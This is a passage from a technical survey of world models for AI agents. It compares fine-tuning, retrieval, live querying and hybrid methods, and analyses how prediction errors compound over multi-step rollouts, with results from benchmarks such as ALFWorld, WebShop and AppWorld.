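Xu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning taught the model surface patterns in the text, while rewarding similarity in meaning taught it more about how the environment works. A model that has learned only to write observations may also have partly forgotten how to act. Li and colleagues retrained their agent on examples of good actions before starting reinforcement learning, which would help explain why they got better results from the same kind of fine-tuning in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. A separate world model avoids this forgetting because the agent's own weights don't change.

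The two kinds of training also changed different parts of what the network computes. When Xu and colleagues removed the part of the task-training weight changes that lay along the 500 main output directions of the prediction training, the agent still solved 84.9% of the tasks in unfamiliar rooms. When they kept only that part, it solved 56.8%. Most of what the agent learned from the tasks was therefore separate from what it had learned by predicting, so one kind of training cannot simply replace the other.

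Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, warn that an agent may learn the form of a forecast without learning to forecast. They call this the format-capability gap, and address it by adding forecasts much earlier in training. They took trajectories containing 200 billion tokens and, before some of the actions, inserted text that summarised what happened later and estimated the chance of success. A smaller fine-tuning stage then taught the agent when to write such forecasts.

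In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewards accurate forecasts as well as correct answers. One part of the reward checks whether the events that the agent predicted really happened. Another scores its stated confidence q as

R = I − (q − I)²

where I is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent that states 80% confidence earns 0.96 if it succeeds and −0.64 if it fails. With 30% confidence, a failure costs only 0.09, so the agent gains by admitting doubt.

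Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a 2-billion-parameter model. The table shows its average accuracy on seven sets of questions that require a search tool, and on problems from the AIME mathematics competition:

| Training | Search questions | AIME problems |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 46.1% | 28.0% |
| Forecasts added only in later training | 47.0% | 28.0% |
| Method based on Early Experience | 48.4% | 28.6% |
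| Full method | 50.6% | 29.5% |

Adding forecasts only in later training made little difference, as the researchers expected. But the full method's lead over the method based on Early Experience is also small, given how much more training data it uses. Zhang and colleagues chose a 2-billion-parameter model partly because training a larger one at this scale would be too expensive, so it is unclear how much a stronger agent would gain.

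An agent with built-in prediction also stores its knowledge of the environment in its own weights, so a developer who switches to a new backbone model has to repeat the training. A separate world model can serve any agent that uses the same actions.

### Predicting progress instead of observations

The exact text of a search result or a test report is hard to predict, and an agent can often get it by running the search or the test. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Editing World Model*, therefore trained a model to predict whether the agent's next step will help complete the task. They were concerned that an agent may treat a guess as a fact or continue with an outdated plan, and that such mistakes stay in its history and mislead later steps.

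The model reads the history, the agent's latest reasoning and its proposed action, then labels the step critical, exploratory or noisy. A critical step is necessary for the solution, an exploratory one reduces uncertainty, and a noisy one contributes little or leads the wrong way. The agent carries out critical and exploratory steps unchanged. If the step is noisy, the model rewrites the reasoning and the action, and the agent carries out the new action in the real environment.

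A strong language model created the labels by reading complete successful trajectories and judging each step with knowledge of how it turned out. The trained model has to predict the label without that knowledge. It learned first from about 52 billion tokens of trajectories and related data, then from 120,000 selected examples, half of them labels and half rewritten steps.

On a test of 3,000 steps, the model scored 70.5% on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives the three labels equal weight. The best general model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 59.9%. Sun and colleagues then tested agents of three sizes on six benchmarks covering web search, terminal tasks and programming:

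| Agent | On its own | Best alternative method | With the editing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 28.5% | 35.1% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.5% | 38.9% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 42.2% | 45.6% | 48.8% |

The alternative methods generated up to three candidate actions or complete attempts, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the best. The editing model beat them by 3.2 to 6.7 points.

Having a specially trained model rewrite some of the agent's actions helped even when the steps were chosen at random. On three of the benchmarks, Sun and colleagues had the model rewrite randomly chosen steps as often as it normally would. The largest agent's score rose by an average of 2.7 points, about a third of the 8.2-point gain when the model chose which steps to rewrite.

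The editing model helped a stronger agent less. With Qwen3.5-Plus as the agent, success on a web-search benchmark rose from 44.1% to 52.7%, but results on terminal and programming tasks improved little. Sun and colleagues think this was probably because the agent was much more capable than the model correcting it.

The method avoids the hardest part of prediction, but the agent still doesn't know what its action will do. A label such as "critical" doesn't include which item is in the shopping cart or what an order will cost. The agent can learn these details only by acting, which is fine for a search query but risky for a purchase.

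## Direct comparisons of retrieval and fine-tuning

An experiment that compares a transition store with a fine-tuned world model should use the same recorded transitions for learning, the same backbone model, the same agent acting on the forecasts, the same test situations and the same metric for both methods. If any of these differs, it could explain a gap in the scores.

Few published comparisons meet this standard. WebATLAS and Plan-and-Act, for example, ran on different backbone models. RAWM and WorldEvolver both predict from retrieved transitions, but neither paper tests its method against a fine-tuned model. Ashok and colleagues point out this gap and ran the comparison in October 2026.

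### Why scores from different papers can't be subtracted

The 43-point gap between the scores published for a fine-tuned model and for WorldEvolver does not measure what fine-tuning adds. In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues report 99.87% exact match in ALFWorld for a fine-tuned model. Zhang and colleagues report at most 56.41% for WorldEvolver, using test trajectories from the benchmark that Li and colleagues built.

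Scores from the two papers are hard to compare, even for models with neither fine-tuning nor memory. In the WorldEvolver tests, three such models predicted between 1.6% and 3.6% of ALFWorld observations exactly. In *From Word to World*, seven general models without examples predicted between 35% and 65%. Stronger models could explain part of this difference, but the prompts probably explain more.

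The models that Li and colleagues tested were given the contents of every container at the start, so they could sometimes copy the answer. For one closed cabinet, the description already included the words "on the cabinet 3, you see a mug 1". The models were also given the whole history of the game, which showed how its replies are worded. The model without memory in the WorldEvolver tests was given neither, so it had to guess both the contents and the wording.

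Ashok and colleagues used a third version of ALFWorld, with a different kind of score:

| ALFWorld test | Li and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Ashok and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the world model sees | The starting contents of every container, and the whole history | The task, the current observation and the action, plus any retrieved records | The history, the current room, what the agent is carrying and the allowed commands |
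| What earns a good score | The exact text, and the right signal for whether the task is complete | The exact text | A high rating from a language model, from 1 to 10 |
| Score with no training or records | 35% to 65% | 1.6% to 3.6% | About 4 |
| Best score | 99.87%, with fine-tuning | 56.41%, with retrieval | 7.84, with both |

Measuring what fine-tuning would add to WorldEvolver requires either fine-tuning a model on the inputs that WorldEvolver receives or giving WorldEvolver the description of the house.

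### The same transitions, used in two ways

Ashok and colleagues recorded an agent's transitions on training tasks and used them to build two world models. For one, they fine-tuned a language model to write the next observation. For the other, they left the model frozen, retrieved the five most similar transitions for each forecast and put them in the prompt.

A frozen agent used both world models in the same way. At each step it listed five possible actions in order of preference, and the world model predicted the result of each one. The agent's own language model rated the five results from 1 to 10, and the agent took the action with the highest-rated result.

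They ran this test with four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-4-26B and Gemma-4-31B) in five environments. Three are ALFWorld, TextWorld and WebShop, and the other two involve conversation. In Sotopia, the agent negotiates with another language model that has its own goal and a secret, and the world model predicts the partner's next reply. In Chameleon, played here with three players, the agent knows the secret word and gives the first clue, and a judge later guesses which player does not know the word. The world model predicts the other players' clues and the judge's verdict.

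Ashok and colleagues also gave the agent perfect forecasts by querying the real environment. They divided every agent's total reward by the reward it earned with perfect forecasts, so a score of 1 means that the forecasts were as useful as perfect ones. In the table, each cell shows the score with fine-tuning first and with retrieval second:

| Environment | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-4-26B | Gemma-4-31B |
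|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.46 / 0.36 | 0.54 / 0.39 | 0.86 / 0.81 | 0.89 / 0.86 |
| TextWorld | 0.15 / 0.11 | 0.57 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.17 | 0.92 / 0.90 |
| WebShop | 0.49 / 0.24 | 0.58 / 0.33 | 0.53 / 0.35 | 0.94 / 0.92 |
| Sotopia | 0.90 / 0.86 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.98 / 0.97 |
| Chameleon | −0.52 / 0.33 | −3.88 / 0.64 | 0.48 / 0.66 | 0.73 / 0.87 |

Fine-tuning won in 15 of the 20 combinations, and one was a tie. Retrieval won with all four models in Chameleon.

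Fine-tuning's lead varied widely between models. In WebShop it was 0.18 to 0.25 with the three weaker models. With Gemma-4-31B, the strongest of the four, fine-tuning led by no more than 0.03 in any environment. That agent already scored 0.90 in WebShop without forecasts, so neither method could improve it much.

Counting wins also doesn't show how badly fine-tuning did in one case, Mistral-7B in Chameleon. Fine-tuning was usually slightly better than retrieval, but over all 20 combinations it averaged 0.38 and retrieval averaged 0.61. Without the Mistral-7B result in Chameleon, both averages are 0.61.

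The Chameleon scores need some caution because the paper describes the scoring in two conflicting ways. The main text says the agent loses a point if the judge accuses it, while an appendix says this cannot happen in the version tested. Several scores are below zero, which is possible only if the penalty applied.

### When simple prompting was enough

The experiment also included agents that used neither method. One made no forecasts, one got its forecasts from a frozen model without records, and one used a frozen model with five randomly chosen transitions. Ashok and colleagues report that at least one of these agents beat fine-tuning or retrieval in nine of the 20 combinations, but beat both in only three, all in TextWorld. With Mistral-7B, for example, forecasts from the frozen model alone scored 0.63, compared with 0.57 for fine-tuning and 0.55 for retrieval.

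Forecasts made without recorded transitions lowered the scores of the strongest model, Gemma-4-31B. In WebShop, it scored 0.90 without forecasts and 0.60 with forecasts from the frozen model alone. In ALFWorld, its score fell from 0.82 to 0.67. Both retrieval and fine-tuning reversed these losses, which supports using recorded transitions more than it supports either method of using them.

### Accurate forecasts and useful forecasts

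A language model also rated how well each forecast matched the real observation. On average, fine-tuned models scored 4.87 out of 10 and retrieval scored 4.74. Retrieval's forecasts scored higher in Sotopia with all four models and in TextWorld with three, but in those cases the agent usually earned less reward with retrieval and never earned more.

A less accurate method can be more useful because the agent only has to rank five candidate actions. Getting a room's furniture wrong in all five forecasts doesn't affect the agent's choice, but wrongly predicting that a door will open can. In most of these cases, choosing a method on accuracy alone would have meant choosing the less useful one.

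Ashok and colleagues contrast their results with studies of question answering, where retrieval often beats fine-tuning. Retrieval may do better there because documents often contain the answer to a factual question, so a model with the right passage can copy it. A world model more often has to apply a rule to a situation that no record describes exactly, and training on many examples may teach such rules better than reading five.

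### How much experience each method needs

Ashok and colleagues repeated the test with between 10 and 2,560 recorded transitions. In TextWorld and Sotopia, retrieval nearly reached its best performance with only 40 transitions, and adding more either didn't help or made it slightly worse. Fine-tuning yielded almost no reward with very few transitions, but it began to improve quickly at about 80 and kept improving as the data grew.

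Forty transitions are easy to collect. The explorers with personas recorded up to 300 steps on each website. A team that has just started exploring a site would therefore do better with retrieval.

The experiment may understate what fine-tuning can do with more data. In Li and colleagues' tests, accuracy in the text games levelled off at about 20,000 trajectories. Even at one step per trajectory, that is nearly eight times the largest data set that Ashok and colleagues tried in this comparison.

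The kind of experience also mattered. At some steps, Ashok and colleagues replaced the agent's task with an instruction to try interesting actions. Fine-tuning worked best with this instruction at 75% of steps, and retrieval at 50%. Both did worst when the agent explored at every step or at none. Ashok and colleagues suspect that too much exploration fills the store with unrelated transitions, which searches then return.

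No single set of transitions suits both methods, which complicates the rule that both should learn from the same ones. The main comparison used transitions from an agent that only pursued its tasks, one of the two worst settings for each method. A developer would choose the best mix for their method, so a comparison would be closer to real use if each method had the same number of transitions, collected differently for each.

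The main comparison also put retrieval at a disadvantage by searching with the joined text instead of the two-stage method, which did much better in TextWorld. Fine-tuning led by only 0.02 to 0.04 in TextWorld, so a better search might have reversed the result. A reversal is less likely in WebShop, where fine-tuning led by much more with the weaker models.

### Training the search instead of the model

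RAWM offers a compromise, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Integration of External Knowledge to LLM-based World Models*, describe. The language model that writes the forecast stays frozen, and so does the large model that turns text into embeddings. Training changes only a small network that adjusts the embeddings before the search:

e_query = ψ(φ(s, a))

e_record = ψ(φ(s, a, s′))

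Here φ is the frozen embedding model and ψ is the small network. The query contains the current state s and the proposed action a. A stored record also contains the state s′ that followed. RAWM retrieves the records whose adjusted embeddings are closest to the query and puts them in the prompt, with the most similar one last.

The records aren't labelled as helpful or unhelpful, so RAWM uses reinforcement learning to learn which ones to rank first. It retrieves some records, has the frozen model make a forecast, and uses the forecast's accuracy as the reward. PPO, a standard algorithm, then updates ψ in small, limited steps to make searches that lead to accurate forecasts more likely.

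In the number puzzle Game24, a player combines four numbers to make 24. If the numbers are 10, 3, 6 and 4 and the player divides 6 by 3, the world model should predict that 10, 2 and 4 remain. The most helpful stored record is probably another division, even if its numbers are quite different. An embedding model trained on ordinary text won't necessarily rank that record first.

Yang and colleagues tested RAWM on Game24, a block-stacking puzzle and BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows written instructions. Its forecasts were more accurate than those of the same model without retrieval and those of a system that searched with the untrained embeddings. However, Game24 and the block puzzle each have fewer than 10,000 possible transitions, so stored experience can cover a much larger share of them than it could in a shop with a million products.

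The result supports training the search, but it does not show whether a trained search would match a fine-tuned world model. WorldEvolver's lead over RAWM doesn't show this either, because the version of RAWM in that comparison lacked ψ. Ashok and colleagues also conclude that adapting the retriever to its environment could bring large gains, since their retriever often missed the most useful record.

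### Training a model to use what it retrieves

Ashok and colleagues combined the two methods. They retrieved similar transitions for every training example, put them in the prompt, and fine-tuned the model to predict the next observation. The model could learn both the general rules of an environment and when to rely on a retrieved record.

The search excluded every transition from the same episode as the step being predicted. Neighbouring steps of a game share most of their text, so the search could otherwise easily find the step just after the one being predicted, and the model would learn to copy the answer.

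The hybrid earned the highest reward in 17 of the 20 combinations. It averaged 77% of the score achieved with perfect forecasts, and the next-best method averaged 60%. In WebShop it averaged 0.79 across the four models, compared with 0.64 for fine-tuning and 0.46 for retrieval. It lost twice in Sotopia, by less than 0.01 each time, and once in Chameleon with Mistral-7B, where it scored 0.33 and retrieval scored 0.64.

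Part of the hybrid's lead over plain retrieval may come from its improved two-stage search, which plain retrieval did not use. The better search doesn't explain the hybrid's lead over fine-tuning, which used no search.

These results favour retrieval for a developer with a few dozen transitions and fine-tuning for one with many more, especially if the backbone model is small. They also give developers who fine-tune a world model good reason to keep the store of past experience.

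### Reading the current state

All of these methods learn from past transitions, which may be out of date. Agentic World Modeling (AWM) instead lets a frozen model query the live environment for current facts.

For each action in an imagined attempt, AWM starts a separate copy of the model to predict the result. The copy can make up to six read-only queries but returns only its prediction, which keeps search results out of the main model's prompt. Without this separation, AWM used about nine times as many tokens on a sample of office tasks.

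The earlier example of three lookups with ten possible results each is one case of a general bound that Li and colleagues, who built AWM, prove. If a prediction depends on D lookups in a row with K possible results each, a model that follows the trail needs at most D + 1 reads. A system that must choose all its reads in advance needs at least

(1 − δ − 1/β) × K^D

where δ is the error rate it is allowed and β is the length of the answer in bits. The reason is that the final record could be any of K^D records, so M reads chosen in advance find it with a probability of at most M/K^D. If they miss it, the system can only guess, and the 1/β term allows for lucky guesses. In the earlier example, an allowed error of 10% and a long answer give close to 900 reads.

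Li and colleagues constructed this worst case for the proof. Choosing records in advance works well if the proposed action already identifies the right ones. In a test that allowed six reads under either method, choosing in advance lowered GPT-5.4's task success by about 5 points on the easiest tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, and by about 16 points on the hardest.

The pattern fits the theory, but those figures need to be replicated. Li and colleagues ran the same test with a second model, Qwen3.5-35B, and the two models lost the same number of tasks in seven of the eight task groups. That would be very unlikely if the runs were independent.

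### Live reading against a trained world model

Li and colleagues compared AWM with SIMIA, a prompted model that predicts each result in one go, and with a trained world model. The trained model was the smaller version of Qwen-AgentWorld, which is built on the same Qwen3.5-35B model that AWM used. The table shows task success when the agent imagined 16 complete attempts, picked the one that looked best and carried it out:

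| Tasks | Number of tasks | Prompted model | Trained model | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, airline | 50 | 52.0% | 64.0% | 76.0% |
| Customer service, retail | 114 | 14.0% | 62.3% | 79.8% |
| AppWorld, level 1 | 129 | 31.8% | 53.5% | 64.3% |
| AppWorld, level 2 | 198 | 12.6% | 32.3% | 48.5% |
| AppWorld, level 3 | 258 | 6.2% | 13.2% | 33.3% |
| OfficeBench, one application | 93 | 24.7% | 67.7% | 72.0% |
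| OfficeBench, two applications | 95 | 21.1% | 65.3% | 74.7% |
| OfficeBench, three applications | 112 | 7.1% | 33.0% | 42.0% |

The customer-service tasks come from the τ-bench benchmark, and OfficeBench covers programs such as spreadsheets and email. AWM beat the trained model by an average of 12.36 percentage points across these eight groups and across runs with one, four and 16 imagined attempts.

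AWM led the prompted model by an average of 40.07 points across three backbone models. On Qwen3.5-35B, the only backbone for which a trained model was available, AWM's live reading beat the prompted model by about 37 points, and the trained model beat it by about 24.

This comparison keeps the backbone, tasks and metric the same, but it does not show that live reading beats fine-tuning in general. Li and colleagues used the released version of Qwen-AgentWorld, a general model, and did not train it further on records from these applications. Ashok and colleagues, by contrast, trained each world model on transitions from the environment where they tested it.

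AWM also had tools that the trained model lacked. Li and colleagues say that every method could use the same application data, but the other two methods had to select it before making a forecast. AWM could also run programs, and removing that ability lowered its success with Qwen3.5-35B by 4 to 7 points on each benchmark. Nobody has yet tested a trained world model that can query the live system and run programs, although AWM's design does not rule this out.

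Even with live reading, AWM makes many errors. With Qwen3.5-35B, it predicted 82.2% of observations correctly in OfficeBench but only 41.1% in AppWorld. An agent that could try its 16 attempts in real copies of AppWorld would succeed on 81.4% of tasks, compared with 45.3% for AWM.

A transition store might prevent some of those errors. A read-only query can show whether a file exists, but not what the system returns when the file is deleted. A recorded deletion shows that response, including the wording of any error message. A world model could take current facts from the live system and typical responses from a store, but AWM has no such store.

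## How prediction errors grow over several steps

Only the first prediction in a rollout starts from a page the agent has seen. Each later one starts from a predicted page, so a world model that is usually right about one click can still be wrong about where ten clicks lead.

### The arithmetic of compounding

Suppose that each prediction is right with probability p, independently of the others, and that a rollout never recovers from a mistake. The chance that a rollout of H steps is right throughout is then p^H. This formula is a derivation from strong assumptions, but published one-step accuracies provide realistic values for p:

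| World model and environment | One-step accuracy p (measured) | Chance that the whole rollout is right (calculated) | Longest rollout more likely right than wrong (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 0.9987 | 0.9987^30 = 0.96 | 532 steps |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, ScienceWorld | 0.986 | 0.986^30 = 0.66 | 49 steps |
| WorldEvolver with Gemma-4-26B, ALFWorld | 0.53 | 0.53^3 = 0.15 | 1 step |

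A difference of just over one percentage point per step becomes a difference of about 30 points after 30 steps.

Real rollouts can be more or less accurate than the formula predicts. If the model describes a kitchen wrongly and the agent walks into the next room, the model may describe that room correctly, and the error no longer matters. But if the model puts a mug in the wrong cupboard, its later predictions about the mug will probably be wrong too, because it bases them on its earlier predictions.

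### A bound from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has an older result on the same problem, the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, introduced. It compares an agent that follows one policy in the real environment with the same agent following the same policy in an imperfect model, and limits how far apart the total rewards can be. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a version for H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step:

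|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R H + ε_T H(H − 1)/4

Here V is the expected total reward in the real environment and V̂ is the expected total in the model. ε_R is the largest error in the predicted reward. ε_T is the largest error in the predicted next-state probabilities, summed over all possible next states. If the environment is deterministic and the model gives the true next state a probability of p, then ε_T is 2(1 − p).

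The second term grows with the square of the horizon because an early mistake can affect every later reward. A mistake at the first step can affect H − 1 later rewards, a mistake at the second step can affect H − 2, and so on, which adds up to H(H − 1)/2.

With p = 0.986 and perfectly predicted rewards, the bound is 6.1 points out of a possible 30 after 30 steps, and 24.8 out of 60 after 60 steps. These figures are illustrative, because the lemma requires a p that holds in every state, and 98.6% is an average over test cases.

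The fine-tuned model's accuracy in WebShop is p = 0.79, which gives a bound of 91 points after 30 steps. That bound is useless because the total can't exceed 30. Lobel and Parr explain that the original formula keeps adding errors even after their combined probability has passed 100%. Their tighter version tracks how much probability the real and predicted futures still share. After t steps they share at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t, which equals p^t in a deterministic environment, so the simple formula for compounding is also the worst case in their proof. The tighter bound is 5.4 points in the ScienceWorld example and 25.2 in the WebShop example.

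In many agent tasks, such as buying a product in WebShop, the only reward comes at the end. By the same argument, the error in expected reward is then at most 1 − p^H. This bound approaches 1 as the horizon H grows, instead of increasing with the square of H.

The lemma compares the same policy in the model and in the real environment, but an agent that plans with a model also uses it to choose what to do. Lobel and Parr show that the loss from this choice can be twice as large as the bound, because the model's estimate may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the best one. Kearns and Singh also assumed that the agent can observe the environment's state, which is rarely possible on a website.

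Researchers who use learned models in reinforcement learning have often kept their rollouts short because prediction errors grow as rollouts get longer. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes a common limit of about ten steps to the quadratic growth in error.

### Replaying rollouts in the real environment

In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues measured the consistency ratio, which compares the success rate of plans replayed from the world model with the agent's ordinary success rate. They tested the fine-tuned Qwen model with seven agents, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

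Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, put the average length of a rollout in TextWorld and WebShop at about ten steps, so the table uses that length for its calculated column:

| Environment | One-step exact match (measured) | Ten steps all right, p^10 (calculated) | Average consistency ratio (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.87% | 99% | 0.96 |
| ScienceWorld | 98.60% | 87% | 0.91 |
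| TextWorld | 70.60% | 3% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.05% | 10% | 0.67 |

The last two columns measure different things, because a plan can succeed even if the model got some observations wrong. Still, the simple formula roughly matches the results in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, but matches them very poorly in TextWorld. By the formula, a ten-step TextWorld rollout would almost never be correct at every step, yet replayed plans succeeded 91.6% of the time, compared with 99.5% when the agents played the real game. In WebShop, where one-step accuracy was higher, success fell from 30.2% to 20.1%.

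The published WebShop ratio, 0.67, is one average success rate divided by another, which gives more weight to more successful agents. Averaging the seven agents' own ratios gives 0.59, and those ratios vary widely, so the published figure is uncertain.

The ratio also depends on how well the agent does without the world model. Huang and colleagues repeated the WebShop test with GPT-4o and the same fine-tuned model:

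| WebShop test with GPT-4o | Ordinary success | Success of replayed plans | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 29.4% | 16.5% | 0.56 |
| Huang and colleagues | 19.0% | 17.5% | 0.92 |

The replays did about equally well in both studies. Nearly all of the difference between the ratios comes from GPT-4o's ordinary success rate, so a ratio near 1 can mean that the world model is accurate or that the agent's ordinary success rate was low.

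Huang and colleagues therefore prefer a stricter measure, the pairwise consistency ratio: of the tasks the agent solves in the real environment, the share it also solves when it replays the plan from the world model. GPT-4o solved 38 of their 200 WebShop tasks in the real shop. Its replayed plans solved 35, but only about 29 of these were among the original 38, which gives a pairwise ratio of 0.76. The ordinary ratio masks most of the roughly nine lost tasks because it also counts replay successes on other tasks.

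### Why exact match is a poor guide

Exact match counts every difference in the text as an equally serious error, but in TextWorld many differences are only in wording. If the model describes a room differently but includes the same key and the same door, the agent's next command still works in the real game.

In WebShop, the agent often clicks on something that appears only on the predicted page. Li and colleagues attribute the low consistency there mainly to search results, which can contain many different combinations of products. If the model invents a product and the agent clicks on it, the replay fails because the real page doesn't list it. An error in the search results can therefore ruin a plan even if the model correctly predicts the result of every later click.

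Huang and colleagues tested how well different measures recognise a harmful error. They edited real observations in two ways, removing either content that the agent didn't need or the object of the agent's next action. A useful measure should give the first edit a higher score:

| Measure | Irrelevant content removed | Target removed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0% | 0% |
| Word overlap (token F1) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
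| BERTScore, which compares meanings | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Rating by GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Agreement on the agent's next action | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Behaviour score | 0.76 | 0.10 |

The observation that made the agent's next action impossible scored best on word overlap, BERTScore and the GPT-4o rating. Removing only that action's target leaves most of the text unchanged, so the result looks very similar to the original.

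The behaviour score in the last row is the researchers' own. A frozen language model, acting as a reference agent, reads the real observation and the predicted one. In each case it gives a probability to the action that followed in the recorded trajectory. The score is

exp(−|ℓ_pred − ℓ_real|)

where each ℓ is the average log-probability per token of that action. Suppose the average probability is 0.8 after the real page and 0.2 after the predicted one. The score is then 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. It would also be 0.25 if the two probabilities were swapped, because a simulated page that makes the right action too obvious is misleading too.

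Huang and colleagues used this score as the reward to train the fine-tuned world models further by reinforcement learning. The Llama-based WebShop model's exact match fell slightly, from 77.4% to 76.0%, but its pairwise ratio with GPT-4o rose from 0.71 to 0.89. The size of this gain is uncertain because it amounts to only about seven tasks and each model had one training run. The results across two environments, two world models and four agents are better evidence than any single gain, since the pairwise ratio improved in 13 of 16 combinations and stayed the same in the other three.

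A comparison model trained to maximise word overlap did worse with weaker agents. In WebShop, with the Llama-based model and an agent running on Qwen3-32B, this training lowered the pairwise ratio from 0.49 to 0.36, while training on the behaviour score raised it to 0.52.

### Successes that exist only in the model

A world model can also make a task too easy. Huang and colleagues had a very small agent, Qwen3-0.6B, attempt 200 TextWorld games inside the fine-tuned Qwen world model. It appeared to win 85, but none of these wins was real. Training with the behaviour score reduced the false wins to 19.

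The training data may be partly responsible, because they probably contain few failed TextWorld games. A model that has mostly seen successful games may predict that an agent can unlock a door without the key.

Wrongly predicted successes are especially harmful in look-ahead because the agent chooses the rollout with the best predicted result. Suppose an agent compares ten plans that would all fail, and the world model has a 5% chance of wrongly predicting success for each. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one plan looks successful is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Comparing more rollouts therefore does not necessarily make the choice safer.

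### Starting from a real page

Li and colleagues found that starting WebShop rollouts from real search results made them much more reliable, raising the consistency ratio with GPT-4o from 56% to nearly 100%. The world model no longer had to predict which products the search would return, which is the hardest part of a WebShop task to predict.

The size of this improvement depends on the low starting ratio of 56%. Huang and colleagues' repeat test gave 92% without real search results, leaving much less room for improvement. The principle is still sensible, since a page the agent has seen contains no prediction error.

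The result also suggests that an agent should begin its look-ahead after the steps it can safely run for real. A search changes nothing in the shop, so the agent can run it and predict only what follows, including the purchase. This doesn't help when an early step is itself risky, such as sending a message whose reply the agent needs to predict.

### How far ahead to look

Mei and colleagues measured task success on OSWorld and WebArena at look-ahead horizons of one to four steps. They tested R-WoM, which bases its rollouts on retrieved tutorials, and WebDreamer, which relies on the language model's own knowledge. WebDreamer improved at first but levelled off and then declined beyond two steps. R-WoM improved up to about three steps before declining, and it scored higher than WebDreamer at every horizon.

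A simple calculation illustrates why better evidence might move the best horizon by only one step. Suppose the benefit of a correct forecast grows in proportion to its length, and a wrong forecast is worth nothing. The expected benefit is then proportional to H × p^H:

| One-step accuracy p | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 3 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | **0.72** | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.98 | **1.03** | 0.96 |
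| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.62 | 2.19 | **2.62** |

Under these assumptions, raising p from 0.6 to 0.7 lengthens the best horizon from two steps to three. Mei and colleagues did not measure p for these rollouts, so the table is only a possible explanation, not an estimate of either system's accuracy.

The best horizon also varies between experiments. WebDreamer worked best with a single step in Gu and colleagues' original tests. Mei and colleagues used different backbone models and a different set of tasks, all of which had matching tutorials. A rollout's reliability depends on the agent as well as the world model, because the agent must choose a sensible action at each imagined step.

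A short look-ahead can help even where full rollouts are unreliable. Huang and colleagues let an agent compare the predicted results of up to five candidate actions in WebShop, using the fine-tuned Qwen world model:

| Agent | No look-ahead | Look-ahead with the original world model | Look-ahead after training with the behaviour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 24.0% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 26.0% | 26.5% |

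The agents gained 7 to 9.5 percentage points from look-ahead, and training the world model further added at most 1.5 more. Better multi-step consistency probably matters less here because the agent returns to a real page after every action.

### Gaps in a transition store

A transition store avoids one source of compounding error because it returns pages the site has actually shown, so the text doesn't become less accurate with each lookup. However, the store needs a record for every step in the chain.

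If a store covers 80% of steps and the gaps are independent, the chance that it contains every step of a chain is 51% for three steps (0.8^3) and 11% for ten. To complete 90% of three-step chains, it would need to cover about 97% of steps. These figures are calculated, and the papers on stores such as WebATLAS do not report coverage in this form.

Real gaps are unlikely to be independent. Explorers record sequences of connected pages, so they will have most of the chains in a section they explored thoroughly and none from a section they never opened. If they had recorded 80% of the sections completely and skipped the rest, 80% of the chains that stay within one section would be available, whatever their length. An average coverage figure is therefore less useful than knowing which parts of a site the explorers missed.

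With direct lookup, the agent can see that a record is missing, as with the placeholder in WebATLAS. It can then stop its rollout or, if the action is safe, try it for real. A fine-tuned model predicts an outcome for any action, even one unlike anything in its training data. In their survey, Li and colleagues call the resulting drift a recurring problem when agents explore states that are new to the simulator. Some developers reduce this drift by connecting the simulator to a database or limiting the kinds of output it can produce.

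### When two situations look alike

A lookup can also return a real record that belongs to a different situation. Suppose that a shop's checkout page shows the delivery address and a "Place order" button, but not the contents of the cart. An explorer buys one pair of sneakers for 80 dollars, and the store records the result. Later, an agent that was meant to buy one pair clicks "Add to Cart" twice by mistake and reaches the same page:

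| | Explorer's visit | Agent's visit |
|---|---|---|
| Visible page | Address and "Place order" | Address and "Place order" |
| Hidden cart | One pair | Two pairs |
| Action | Click "Place order" | Click "Place order" |
| Real result | Order for 80 dollars | Order for 160 dollars |
| Result from the store | Order for 80 dollars | Order for 80 dollars |

The lookup finds a perfect match, and the record is accurate, but the forecast for the agent is wrong. The states s₁ (one pair) and s₂ (two pairs) produce the same observation, but their transitions T(s₁, a) and T(s₂, a) differ. A lookup that uses only the observation and the action must return the same prediction for both states.

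The same problem can create a false chain from true records. One explorer may have recorded the click that leads to the checkout page, and another may have recorded placing the order with a different cart. The experience store can join the two records because the checkout page looks the same in both, even though no explorer followed that sequence.

Games have the same difficulty. In an Atari game, one visible state can hide different internal conditions (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). In *Mind-Studio*, a language model writes a program that simulates the game, using recorded transitions chosen to expose rules that depend on hidden variables. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the program correctly predicted the player's position after eight frames for 48.7% of the agent's chosen actions, compared with 0.3% for an earlier method.

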